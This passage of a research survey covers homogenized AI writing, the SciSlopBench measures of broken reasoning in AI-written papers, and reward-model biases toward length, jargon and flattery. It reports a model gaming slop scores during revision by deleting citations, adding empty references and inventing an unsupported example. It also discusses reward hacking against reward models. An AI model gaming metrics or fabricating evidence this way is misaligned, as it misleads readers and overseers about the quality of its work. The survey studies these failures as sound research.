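About 70% of the total loss came at the first step. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that answers were already very similar after this step in the same model and three others, and suspect that the base model already favours certain answers. To test this, they trained a base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about time. It still favoured particular images for most topics. When they added one example that began "Time is a sandwich", the model did not adopt the comparison, and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It adopted the sandwich comparison only when they included five to seven copies of the example.

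Fortier and colleagues conclude that training after the initial stage mostly reveals and amplifies a model's existing habits. But a large enough set of examples can apparently also introduce a cliché. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's stories about Elias and lighthouses to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

### Writers who share an assistant

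Similarity between models' answers can spread to people's writing. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which Patel and colleagues summarise, some writers received ideas from a model. Readers judged their stories more creative and better written than those of unaided writers, but the assisted stories were also more similar to each other.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar result for brainstorming. People using ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but their ideas overlapped more with one another's because the model suggested similar things to different users. Padmakumar and He found that essays people wrote with a model trained on human feedback were less varied than those written with a base model.

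In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati and colleagues examine what variation in language tells us about people. Wording can reflect where a writer comes from or which group they belong to, and shared assistants may erase those signs or replace them with the habits of one group. A related review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), is about whether generated text keeps any link to a speaker's traits. A diversity score can't measure that link. If an assistant gave each user a regional dialect at random, the texts would be varied, but the dialect would reveal nothing about the writer.

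### Whether variety makes a text better to read

Diversity is a property of a set of texts, so increasing it does not necessarily improve any individual text. In an extreme case from Davey and colleagues' study, some small models scored as highly diverse in Japanese and Basque because they were producing gibberish. Raising the temperature causes a milder version of the same problem. According to research cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), temperature is only weakly related to how novel people find a text and more strongly related to incoherence.

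Zhang and colleagues' remedy, *verbalized sampling*, avoids high temperatures. Instead of one joke about coffee, the user asks for five with their probabilities. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by the embedding measure, and people noticed. They rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
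|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for several at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that the probabilities added little or nothing when models listed answers to simple questions. More importantly, the people in Zhang and colleagues' study rated how different the texts were but not how good they were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality, which stayed about the same for poems, but an LLM judge may prefer familiar writing.

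Embedding measures of diversity can also rise without a clear increase in the number of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one such measure nearly tripled, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

Readers often like individual texts from a source whose outputs are repetitive as a whole. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 college-educated readers compared passages by people with passages by prompted models. They preferred the model's passage in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. Another 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages. Those readers may have recognised habits that the others hadn't learned to notice, but other differences in taste could also explain the result.

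Variety has clearer value for someone who wants several options to choose from, or who must read many texts on one subject. It also matters when developers train models on generated text, since repetition can build up from one model to the next. A researcher could test whether similarity itself bothers readers by asking people to rate the same story after they have read none, five or twenty others like it. Lower ratings after more stories would suggest that similarity makes a story worse to read, since its wording would be the same each time.

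## Measuring broken reasoning across a whole scientific paper

A text can avoid stock phrases, padding and blandness and still fail to support its claims. In a scientific paper, the fault is often a mismatch between passages that each look fine alone. Suppose an introduction promises a method that works for any language, the experiments cover only English, and the conclusion repeats the promise. Someone who read only one of these sections would miss the problem, and scoring each section separately would miss it too.

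*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *scientific slop* for recurring failures in the connections between a paper's parts. The researchers defined six such failures, counted them in AI-written and human-written papers, compared the counts with reviewers' ratings, and had language models revise papers to remove them. The counts distinguish AI-written from human-written papers well, but the one that does so most accurately has little to do with reasoning.

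### Six faults and one formula

For each fault, a program divides the paper into units, such as sentences or tables, and calculates the share of units that have the fault:

s = (1/|U|) Σ h(u)

Here |U| is the number of units, and h(u) is 1 if unit *u* has the fault and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a paper has 8 tables and figures, and 6 of them never come up outside their own section. Its score for cross-section references is 6/8 = 0.75. (The real count also includes the sections themselves and any labelled equations, algorithms and theorems.)

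| Group | Measure | Units | A unit has the fault if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Cross-section references | Sections, tables, figures and other labelled objects | No other section refers to it |
| Structure | Macro redundancy | Sentences of at least eight tokens | At least half of it consists of eight-token sequences from earlier sections |
| Argument | Argument graph | Key claims in the introduction | The sentence that best supports it comes later |
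| Argument | Citation isolation | Sentences with citations in the introduction and related work | It neither mentions a second work nor relates two works |
| Artifacts | Figure exposition | Six kinds of explanatory content, such as results or numbered stages | The diagram of the method contains it |
| Artifacts | Evidence gap | The whole paper, if it has a table of results | It shows no example input, output or case |

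The combined score averages the measures within each group and then averages the three groups, leaving out any measure that doesn't apply to the paper.

Fixed rules are enough for four of the measures, but figure exposition and the argument graph need AI models. For the argument graph, one model picks out the introduction's key claims, such as that earlier work falls short or that the new method is better. A second model calculates how much each other sentence *j* raises the probability of claim *i*:

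support(j → i) = average over the claim's tokens of [log P(token | sentence j, earlier tokens) − log P(token | earlier tokens)]

The sentence with the highest value counts as the claim's support, and the claim has the fault if that sentence comes after the claim. This is a rough test of an argument, because a sentence can make a claim more predictable by using the same terms without giving any reason to believe it. Many good writers also state a claim before arguing for it.

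### The 390 pairs

The benchmark, SciSlopBench, pairs each of 390 AI-written papers with a human-written one. FARS, a system described by Tang, Sun and colleagues in *FARS* (2026), produced 143 of the AI papers. It chooses a topic in AI research, runs experiments and writes the paper without human help. The other 247 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference at which AI systems were the main authors and people could be co-authors. The organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage for only 23.3% of submissions. Many of these papers therefore contain substantial human work.

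Every human-written paper had been accepted to the main programme of a leading venue. Each also had to either date from 2024 or earlier or contain at most 5% AI text according to the commercial detector Pangram. Each FARS paper is paired with a human-written paper that makes the same type of contribution, such as a new method or an analysis, and is the closest available match in topic. The matching was looser for Agents4Science, where 206 of the 247 pairs share a type of contribution and 196 share a research problem.

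### One count beats the combination

The main measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the AI paper gets the worse score, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. The last column below gives the share of AI papers that each method catches when its cutoff is set to wrongly flag 5% of human papers.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy | AI papers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | 90.5% | 64.8% |
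| Figure exposition | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Citation isolation | 79.3% | 44.4% |
| Evidence gap | 76.4% | 0% |
| Macro redundancy | 72.3% | 46.7% |
| Argument graph | 58.6% | 15.9% |
| All six combined | 85.9% | 27.2% |
| Binoculars, a text detector | 68.7% | 23.8% |
| CycleReviewer, an automated reviewer | 68.5% | 5.4% |

Binoculars, which compares how predictable the words are to two language models, was the best of three text detectors. It was wrong on 31.3% of pairs, while the combined score was wrong on 14.1%. Oh and colleagues used Pangram to select human papers but didn't include it in this comparison, so a stronger text detector might have come closer to the combined score.

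The count of unmentioned objects worked better alone than with the other five measures, partly because of how the combined score weights them. When all six apply, each counts for a sixth, so the best measure gets no more weight than the argument graph, which barely beats guessing. The evidence gap is always 0 or 1, and it makes up a third of the combined score when a paper has no suitable diagram of its method. A well-connected human paper that shows no example can then look worse than many AI papers. Fitting the weights to the pairs would probably have raised the accuracy, but the score would then detect AI papers more than it described their reasoning.

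Much of the benchmark's accuracy may reflect how AI systems assemble papers rather than broken reasoning. The most accurate count checks whether another section mentions a table, but not whether the mention makes sense. The argument graph comes closest to checking reasoning and is the least accurate. FARS drafts its manuscripts section by section, which could easily lead to repeated sentences and tables that no other section mentions. Tang and colleagues also designed it to write short papers, where there is less need to refer readers back to a table.

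File conversion may also explain some of the difference. The researchers reconstructed the structure of 229 Agents4Science papers from PDFs, but read the human papers from their source files. If the conversion missed references, the AI papers would seem less connected than they are. In 18 papers available in both formats, the conversion found a median of 20 headings, compared with 21 in the source, but the researchers don't give a similar figure for references. They also pool the two sets of AI papers, so it is unclear whether the count works as well on the FARS papers, which needed no conversion.

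### Evidence about origin and evidence about quality

The pairs can't show whether the measures detect AI papers or bad papers. Leading venues had accepted all the human papers, whereas Agents4Science rejected 199 of the 247 submissions in the benchmark. Human reviewers gave FARS papers an average rating of 3.23 out of 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. Any good measure of quality would therefore separate the two groups, even if it had nothing to do with AI.

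To test whether their measures were related to paper quality, Oh and colleagues applied them to 1,177 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They converted each paper's combined score into a probability of AI authorship, using a curve fitted to the FARS pairs. The average probability fell as reviewers' ratings rose, with papers rated 2 averaging 26% and papers rated 9 averaging 12%, though most papers still looked human.

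In each of the nine years, a randomly chosen rejected paper was more likely than not to have a worse score than a randomly chosen accepted one. If the scores had no link with acceptance, that would happen about one time in 500. The years before ChatGPT are the best evidence about quality, because AI authorship can't explain a difference between papers from 2017. The size of the link is less certain. The researchers deliberately included papers from across the range of ratings, and the link would probably be weaker among ordinary submissions, which cluster in the middle. They also analysed preprints, and writers whose papers were accepted may have improved theirs after reading the reviews.

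A further 691 papers from ICLR 2026 had separate ratings for soundness, presentation and contribution. Papers with worse slop scores had lower ratings on all three and overall, and all four correlations were statistically significant. But with about 680 usable papers, even a correlation of 0.08 would be significant. This sample again mixes AI origin with quality, because the researchers chose it to include papers with a lot of AI text, and ICLR had rejected most of those. The slop scores for the 2026 papers leave out the argument graph.

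Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that reviewers object to these faults, because careful authors may both run better experiments and connect their sections better. Reviewers of the FARS papers mentioned weak experiments, such as tests on too few datasets, in 92.9% of reviews. Their ratings for contribution correlated with the overall rating at 0.74, compared with 0.45 for presentation. None of the six measures checks whether a paper has enough evidence for its claims.

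The measures also overlook contradictions, one of the clearest kinds of broken reasoning. In 13.1% of FARS reviews, the reviewer described an inconsistency within the paper, such as different numbers in the abstract and a table. Bianchi and colleagues give an example from Agents4Science in which R² (a measure of how well a model fits the data) is 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in the table. The cross-section score improves when an author cites a table from another section, even if the author misstates the result.

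### Lower scores from worse revisions

Oh and colleagues next tested whether a model could remove the faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 revised every AI paper for up to three rounds under each of several sets of instructions. The general ones were to improve the paper, to improve it with the coding tool Claude Code, or to respond to a review by another model. For *slop-aware revision*, the model received definitions of the faults, advice on fixing them, and a list of where they occurred. It didn't see the formulas or any target score.

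Slop-aware revision often lowered the scores without repairing the reasoning, an example of score gaming:

- **Redundancy.** One sentence repeated the abstract and cited four earlier works. The model removed the repetition along with all four citations, and the paper's redundancy score fell to zero.
- **Cross-section references.** In another paper's conclusion, the model added references to three sections, three tables and two figures. Most only told readers where to look, although the instructions had warned against adding references that the text doesn't use.
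- **Evidence gap.** A third paper showed no examples. The model invented one about a rubber ball falling 5 metres, which appeared nowhere in the manuscript or the experiment records. The evidence-gap score fell from 1 to 0.

The researchers' own method, SciSlopHarness, adds a check after each round of editing. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compares every changed paragraph with the original manuscript and the experiment records, and reverses any change they don't support. In the paper with the overloaded conclusion, SciSlopHarness added a single reference, to a table that supports the paper's claim of robustness, and stated what the table shows. Where the records contained no example, it said so in the paper.

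The next table compares the revised papers with the human average. A positive number means more slop than in human papers and a negative number means less. The last column adds up the distances on all six measures, ignoring the signs.

| Revision | Redundancy | Cross-section references | Citation isolation | Total distance, six measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.399 | +0.201 | +0.289 | 1.780 |
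| General request | +0.314 | +0.193 | +0.279 | 1.682 |
| Response to a review | +0.213 | +0.141 | +0.290 | 1.480 |
| Claude Code | +0.191 | +0.180 | +0.188 | 1.395 |
| Slop-aware revision | −0.400 | −0.660 | −0.411 | 2.307 |
| SciSlopHarness | +0.100 | +0.078 | +0.085 | 0.519 |

SciSlopHarness left a distance of 0.519 from human papers, 63% less than the 1.395 left by Claude Code, the next best method. A developer selecting for low scores on these three measures would have chosen slop-aware revision, which had the lowest scores but finished further from human papers than the unrevised papers did.

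The 63% figure makes SciSlopHarness look somewhat better than it is. SciSlopHarness was the only method that could edit diagrams. On the argument graph, the other four methods have the same distance as the unrevised papers, so the researchers may not have measured it again after revision. SciSlopHarness also got half credit on the evidence gap for stating that a paper had no example, while human papers got no such credit. On the three measures in the table, which avoid these problems, its total distance is still 53% smaller than Claude Code's.

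The distances are also odd. A score can't be below 0, so if slop-aware revision ended 0.400 below the human average for redundancy, that average must be at least 0.4. That would mean human authors copy most of the wording of at least 40% of their sentences from earlier sections, which is implausible. The researchers may have rescaled the distances without describing how, or some figures may be wrong.

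The researchers also removed parts of SciSlopHarness to see what each contributed. They recorded how far the text still was from human papers and how often a round of revision broke a safeguard, for example by losing a number or a cited work. The distances are on a different scale from the totals above.

- With definitions and locations of the faults but no review, the distance was 0.11, and 23% of rounds broke a safeguard.
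- With review alone, the distance was 0.30, and 17% of rounds broke a safeguard.
- With definitions and review but no locations, the distance was 0.25.
- With all three, the distance was 0.17, and no round broke a safeguard.

The version without review scored closest to human papers but damaged the most papers. Review made the score slightly worse but made revisions less likely to damage a paper.

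Even revisions that pass review may not help readers. In one introduction, SciSlopHarness moved a sentence about why runtime feedback is useful from before the description of the method to after it. This improved the argument-graph score from 0.333 to 0, but many readers would prefer to learn why the feedback is useful first. The researchers report no human ratings of the revised papers, so it isn't known whether people would find them better reasoned.

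### Other systems and other fields

The results come from one automated system and one conference, and about 82% of the AI papers are in computer and data sciences. Agents4Science adds some variety, since its authors used GPT, Gemini, Claude and other models. But an AI system that plans and revises a paper as a whole might leave far fewer tables unmentioned than FARS does. The effect of slop-aware revision also suggests that a few instructions could make the most accurate count useless for detection. Some measures may not apply in other fields, since a history article may have no results table or method diagram.

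Other faults vary widely between systems. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers by five automated research systems, including their own. Among the other four, up to 21% of a system's references were to works that don't exist, and between 20% and 80% of a system's papers described a method that matched the code. Their own system had no invented references, and its method descriptions matched the code in 14 of 15 papers. Counts within a document can't reveal these faults. For example, a sentence that compares two invented works would pass the test for citation isolation.

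In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, an applied linguistics study, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the content and cited works of 76 published papers and had them write new introductions. They labelled each passage by its purpose, using a standard account in which an introduction establishes a topic, identifies a gap and presents the study. The human introductions followed 36 different sequences of these purposes, while the sets of generated introductions followed between 8 and 35. A student who knew the models' tendencies read 120 introductions, half of them by Claude, and correctly identified the source of 108.

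Structure can therefore reveal machine origin in linguistics too, but in almost the opposite way. The AI papers in SciSlopBench lack connections that human papers have. In the linguistics introductions, these models nearly always included all three moves, while 28% of the human introductions left out at least one. If a measure counted a missing move as a fault, the published introductions would score worse than the generated ones.

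Sadallah and colleagues also gave the models the definitions of the moves and told them the moves could come in any order. The introductions became more uniform and easier to recognise. The student identified all 30 Claude introductions written with the definitions, but only 24 of the 30 written without them.

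## What reward models reward, and how expert edits correct them

In Oh and colleagues' test, a model lowered its slop scores partly by adding references that readers didn't need. Training gives a model far more opportunity to game scores like this, because the model writes many thousands of answers and changes after each batch to produce more of whatever scored well. The score often comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people tend to choose longer or more polished answers, the reward model will probably reward length and polish.

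### From pairs of answers to a score

A reward model gives each answer a single number, its reward *r*. To fit the rewards to people's choices between two answers, A and B, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Gârbacea and colleagues also used to rank chatbots:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A has a reward of 2.0 and B has 1.2, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that someone prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.449), or about 0.69. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice. It is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if they chose B, so choices with a lower predicted probability change the reward model more.

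Only the difference between the rewards matters, so a choice between two terrible answers counts as much as a choice between two excellent ones. Nothing in the data shows when both answers are terrible.

A slight preference in the data can become an overwhelming one in the trained model. Suppose two kinds of answer are equally good, but one is longer, and people choose the longer one 55% of the time. The formula fits this with a reward difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. In theory, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by the following factor, where β is again how strongly training holds the model near its original behaviour:

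e^(reward difference / β)

A model that originally wrote longer answers half the time would write them 88% of the time with β at 0.1 and 98% with β at 0.05, even though 45% of the original choices were for the shorter answer. The typicality bias that Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose would grow in the same way.

### Five cues that can raise the reward

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) altered one feature of an answer at a time to find out what reward models respond to. Their examples answer a question about the health benefits of exercise.

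| Cue | The altered answer |
|---|---|
| Length | Uses many more words |
| Structure | Turns a sentence into a numbered list |
| Jargon | Replaces "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis" |
| Sycophancy | Begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" |
| Vagueness | Lists general benefits instead of explaining one |

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add the cue and then to remove it, and compared the two rewritten versions. Comparing a rewritten answer with the original would have mixed the effect of the cue with any other effects of rewriting. The method doesn't isolate the cues perfectly. In the length example, the longer answer also contains new facts and more technical language.

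The study tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, on 100 pairs of answers for each cue. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The main results are how often the models and the people preferred the altered answer, and how often the models disagreed with the human majority.

Reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, and people did in 33.7%. Reward models preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people did in 20.9%. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. Independent choices at those rates would disagree on about 49%, so the reward models did not help predict which uses of jargon people would accept.

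Reward models preferred answers with lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred them about as often. The reward models also didn't prefer flattering answers more often than people did, although they often preferred them in different pairs. The LLM judges in the study (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

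Across all five cues, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 39.4% of pairs. Some of that disagreement is noise in the majority vote, since the agreement rates in the appendix imply that all three raters chose the same answer in only about 16% of the length pairs that had a clear majority. Three raters choosing at random between two answers would agree 25% of the time, though these raters could also answer "tie", which makes unanimity rarer. Noise can't easily explain the gap between models and humans in overall preference for length, because random votes would have moved the human figure towards 50%, and it was 33.7%.

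Another weakness of the evidence on vagueness is that the researchers judged those answer pairs themselves, because the questions required specialist knowledge of language technology. They knew what the study was about and could probably tell which answer was vague.

### Where the preference comes from

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one of two answers was a list, people had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time.

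People tolerated jargon in the training data, which seems to conflict with their dislike of it in the altered pairs. A likely reason is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with real knowledge, so people who choose the more knowledgeable answer often choose the one with more jargon. A reward model trained on those choices can learn to reward the jargon itself. When the researchers changed only the wording, most people preferred plain language, but the reward models had no clear preference for it.

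The researchers describe this as models magnifying small imbalances in the data. That description fits lists better than jargon, because the reward models chose jargon slightly less often than the people in the training data had. The study didn't use the reward models to train a chatbot, so it doesn't measure how much further that training would amplify the cues.

### Correcting the data

The proposed correction adds new pairs to the training data. The researchers took pairs in which neither answer contained the cue, used GPT-4o to add it to the answer people had rejected, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each cue and trained the reward models further on them. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for disagreement.

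| Cue | Preference for the altered answer | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance. The models chose the longer answer less often, but they did not clearly get better at identifying which long answers people liked.

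The new pairs always put the cue in the worse answer, so a reward model learns to penalize the cue. This is a mistake for lists, because people in this experiment mostly liked them. Penalizing length can also be a mistake. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) includes cases in which reward models rated a short answer higher even though the question needed a detailed one.

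Correcting one cue at a time also requires someone to name the cue first. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a way to look for such cues during training. A language model compares answers the reward model scored higher with those it scored lower, and lists serious flaws that appear only in the higher-scored answers. These flaws are then penalised. The method depends on a language model recognising the flaws, and GPT-5 missed most of the texts that the copy-editors called slop.

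### What professional writers change

Skilled writers can also correct the text itself. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, 18 writers trained in creative writing edited 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Most were literary fiction, and the rest were travel writing, food writing, personal essays and other genres. Although the prompt had told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, the writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph of roughly 200 words.

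The categories came from an earlier round in which eight writers labelled their own edits freely. The researchers merged the 50 resulting labels into seven faults. Four of them account for 83% of the edits:

| Fault | Share of edits | Model's wording | Writer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward wording | 28% | "the sky seemed to hover" | "the sky hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | "his words slurring together like a sloppy melody" | "His words started to slur" |
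| Unnecessary exposition | 18% | "cast long shadows over the desolate landscape" | "cast a long shadow" |
| Cliché | 17% | "settled over her like a heavy blanket" | "Her mother would never come back" |

The other three faults are purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense. The three models had much the same faults in similar proportions, and the writers rated the quality of the models' writing about equally.

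An edit gives more information than a vote between two paragraphs. If a reader prefers one of two paragraphs about a father and daughter at a restaurant, the vote doesn't show which difference mattered, because the paragraphs may differ in their opening, their length and nearly every sentence. In one of the edits, a writer replaced a phrase about the hum of conversation and clinking chopsticks with "we have our father-daughter dinner". Most of the other words stayed the same, so the change shows where the problem was and what the writer wanted instead. Writers also label each fault and rate the paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

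Editing a paragraph produces a closely matched pair, as altering answers did in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. But with edits, the writer decides what to change, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which faults matter. The disadvantage is cost, since writers received $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours.

To test whether the edits improved the text, the researchers had 12 of the writers rank different versions of 200 paragraphs without knowing who had edited them. Nobody ranked a paragraph they had edited or seen before. The version edited by a writer came first 65% of the time, and the model's original came last 60% of the time. Versions edited by a language model using examples from the writers usually came in between.

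### A reward model trained on edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used a larger version of this collection, with 1,282 pairs, to train and test the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM). The best version is a fairly small language model that learned from 1,000 of the pairs to predict a writer's rating of a paragraph and to pick the edited paragraph from a pair. It doesn't use the Bradley–Terry formula.

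The test combined five sets of comparisons. Experts supplied the preferences in the first four, and members of the public voted in the fifth. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each system chose the preferred text.

| System | Edited paragraphs | Long stories | Author or student imitator | Human or machine text | Public votes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM | 72.6 | 80.6 | 67.3 | 99.8 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
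| Pangram, an AI detector | 56.5 | 72.6 | 47.3 | 100.0 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 41.4 | 85.4 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork 8B, a general reward model | 54.2 | 68.1 | 34.0 | 90.3 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 56.2 | 47.7 | 7.5 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

Skywork 8B, one of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, scores about 93% on RewardBench but only 60.5% on this writing test, so a high score on a general test is a poor guide to how well a reward model judges writing. GPT-4o nearly always preferred machine text to human text, and both GPT-4o and o3 tended to prefer paragraphs that experts had ranked lower.

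The comparisons of human and machine text exaggerate WQRM's advantage. The experts always preferred the human text in these comparisons, so a program that recognises machine text can score 100% without judging quality, as Pangram did. Without them, WQRM averages 67.9%, o3 63.5% and Pangram 56.2%. WQRM's remaining lead is mainly due to the edited paragraphs, which come from the same collection as its training data.

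A more direct test used nine professional writers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Versions of those models trained on the writers' edits then produced 20 revisions of each draft, and WQRM scored the revisions. Three writers ranked the draft, the highest-scoring revision, and a revision chosen at random from those that scored at least as high as the draft.

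The writers preferred the text WQRM scored higher in 66% of cases, and in 72.2% when the scores were more than a point apart. An individual writer agreed with the scores only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, but 80% of the time when it was above three points. WQRM's scores are therefore useful for finding large differences in quality but almost useless for finding small ones.

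The best-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Most of the improvement came from choosing among the revisions, since a typical revision was only slightly better than the draft. Choosing the best of 20 also optimizes only lightly against WQRM. Training a model against it for thousands of steps would give the model many more chances to find text that scores well but reads badly.

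Chakrabarty and colleagues also used the model to compare AI with accomplished authors. They first had to retrain it, because its training data contained only machine-written paragraphs and edited versions of them. They added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, each scored 7.5. The retrained model's median score was 8.9 for award-winning authors and between 4.8 and 6.6 for language models writing from a brief prompt. This is weak evidence of a gap in quality, because the researchers assigned the authors' training scores by reputation and the model may have learned only to recognise literary human prose.

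### Local faults and the slop verdict

If slop is the sum of faults like these, WQRM should be able to identify it. *Measuring AI “Slop” in Text* tested this on the news articles and search answers that copy-editors had marked. The figures are the size of the correlation with WQRM's score:

| What the copy-editors recorded | News articles | Search answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the text was slop | 0.25 | 0.15 |
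| How many passages they marked | 0.48 | 0.19 |

WQRM predicted the number of marked passages in news fairly well, but the slop verdict much less well. This makes sense because it learned from corrections to individual passages, while the verdict also depends on how many faults an editor will tolerate. The copy-editors also hardly agreed with each other on the verdict, which limits how well any model could predict it.

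Search answers were a harder test for other reasons. They averaged about 55 words, much shorter than the paragraphs WQRM was trained on. The verdicts on them also depended more on factual errors, which none of the creative writers' seven faults covers.

### Training on votes for stories

Votes are much easier to collect than edits, and a large enough collection might make up for how little information each vote provides. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) contains 43,827 pairs of stories for training and another 2,480 for testing. The stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like.

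Raw votes are a poor measure of quality, partly because earlier stories have more time to collect them. The researchers therefore used only pairs in which the later story had more votes, by a clear margin. The longer story still won in 65.25% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

This selection mattered more than the amount of data. Without the length correction, a reward model strongly preferred the longer story and its accuracy levelled off at 70%. Without matching by time, accuracy levelled off at 65%. The model trained on the corrected set did better than both, though it had far fewer pairs to learn from.

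The best of the trained models predicted the more popular story in 78% of the test pairs. Among language models without special training for the task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 73%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 70% and Llama 3.1 8B with 58%. Teaching a trained model to write out its reasoning before choosing reduced its accuracy to 72%, although such reasoning usually helps in mathematics.

The advantage of training shrank when the stories came from a model. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the highest- and lowest-scored story for each. People from an online panel preferred the higher-scored story 56.4% of the time. The researchers see this as confirmation that the reward model works on new stories, but the effect is small for a comparison between the extremes of 64 stories. The stories may have been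 too similar for the choice to matter much, as other studies of repeated requests would suggest.

Removing length bias from the votes doesn't prevent other habits from spreading during training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a large model on Reddit story votes, used its judgments to train other reward models, and optimized stories against those. The stories converged in style. The experiment used the large model in place of human readers, so it can't show whether people would have liked the stories.

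### Experts' taste and the public's

A developer who trains a model on edits by graduates of writing programmes may get prose that pleases those graduates and few other people. WQRM matched only 51.0% of public votes. Conversely, the LitBench reward model scored 47% to 50%, close to chance, on three of the four expert sets. It reached 67% on the fourth, which compares an author's writing with a student's imitation. Differences in taste may not be the only cause. The LitBench model was trained on human stories, while most of the expert comparisons involve machine text, and the public votes are on whole chatbot answers, which people may prefer for reasons other than the writing.

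*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares four earlier experiments. Average readers preferred AI writing to human writing in two of them, while literary experts preferred human writing in the other two. The paper also identifies a group of readers, mostly without literary training, who favour accessible text with a rich vocabulary.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked readers to compare passages imitating well-known authors, without knowing which were written by a model, and to explain their preferences. The 28 trained writers preferred the human passage to a prompted model's 82.7% of the time, while the 131 lay readers preferred the model's. Lay readers wrote mostly about flow, organisation and clarity, and often praised a passage for being easier to follow. The trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and how particular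 images or sentence structures contributed to the meaning.

Experts also agree with one another more than general readers do. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, which seems to draw on the same experts and a larger group of general readers, reports a kappa for writing quality of 0.41 among the experts and 0.08, barely above chance, among the general readers. A reward model can therefore learn the experts' preferences more easily, but this doesn't show that it should learn them.

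Agreement among experts can come from shared training as well as from better judgment. Nearly all of these experts were students or graduates of leading American writing programmes, aged 25 to 35, and they had also written the human passages (though none judged their own). *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) collects evidence for and against agreement among experts. In a 2004 study, Baer, Kaufman and Gentile found that raters agreed to an extremely high degree on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. But in 1975, somebody retyped Jerzy Kosinski's novel *Steps*, which had won the National Book Award, and submitted it under a false name. The publisher Houghton Mifflin admired the "writing and style" but rejected it.

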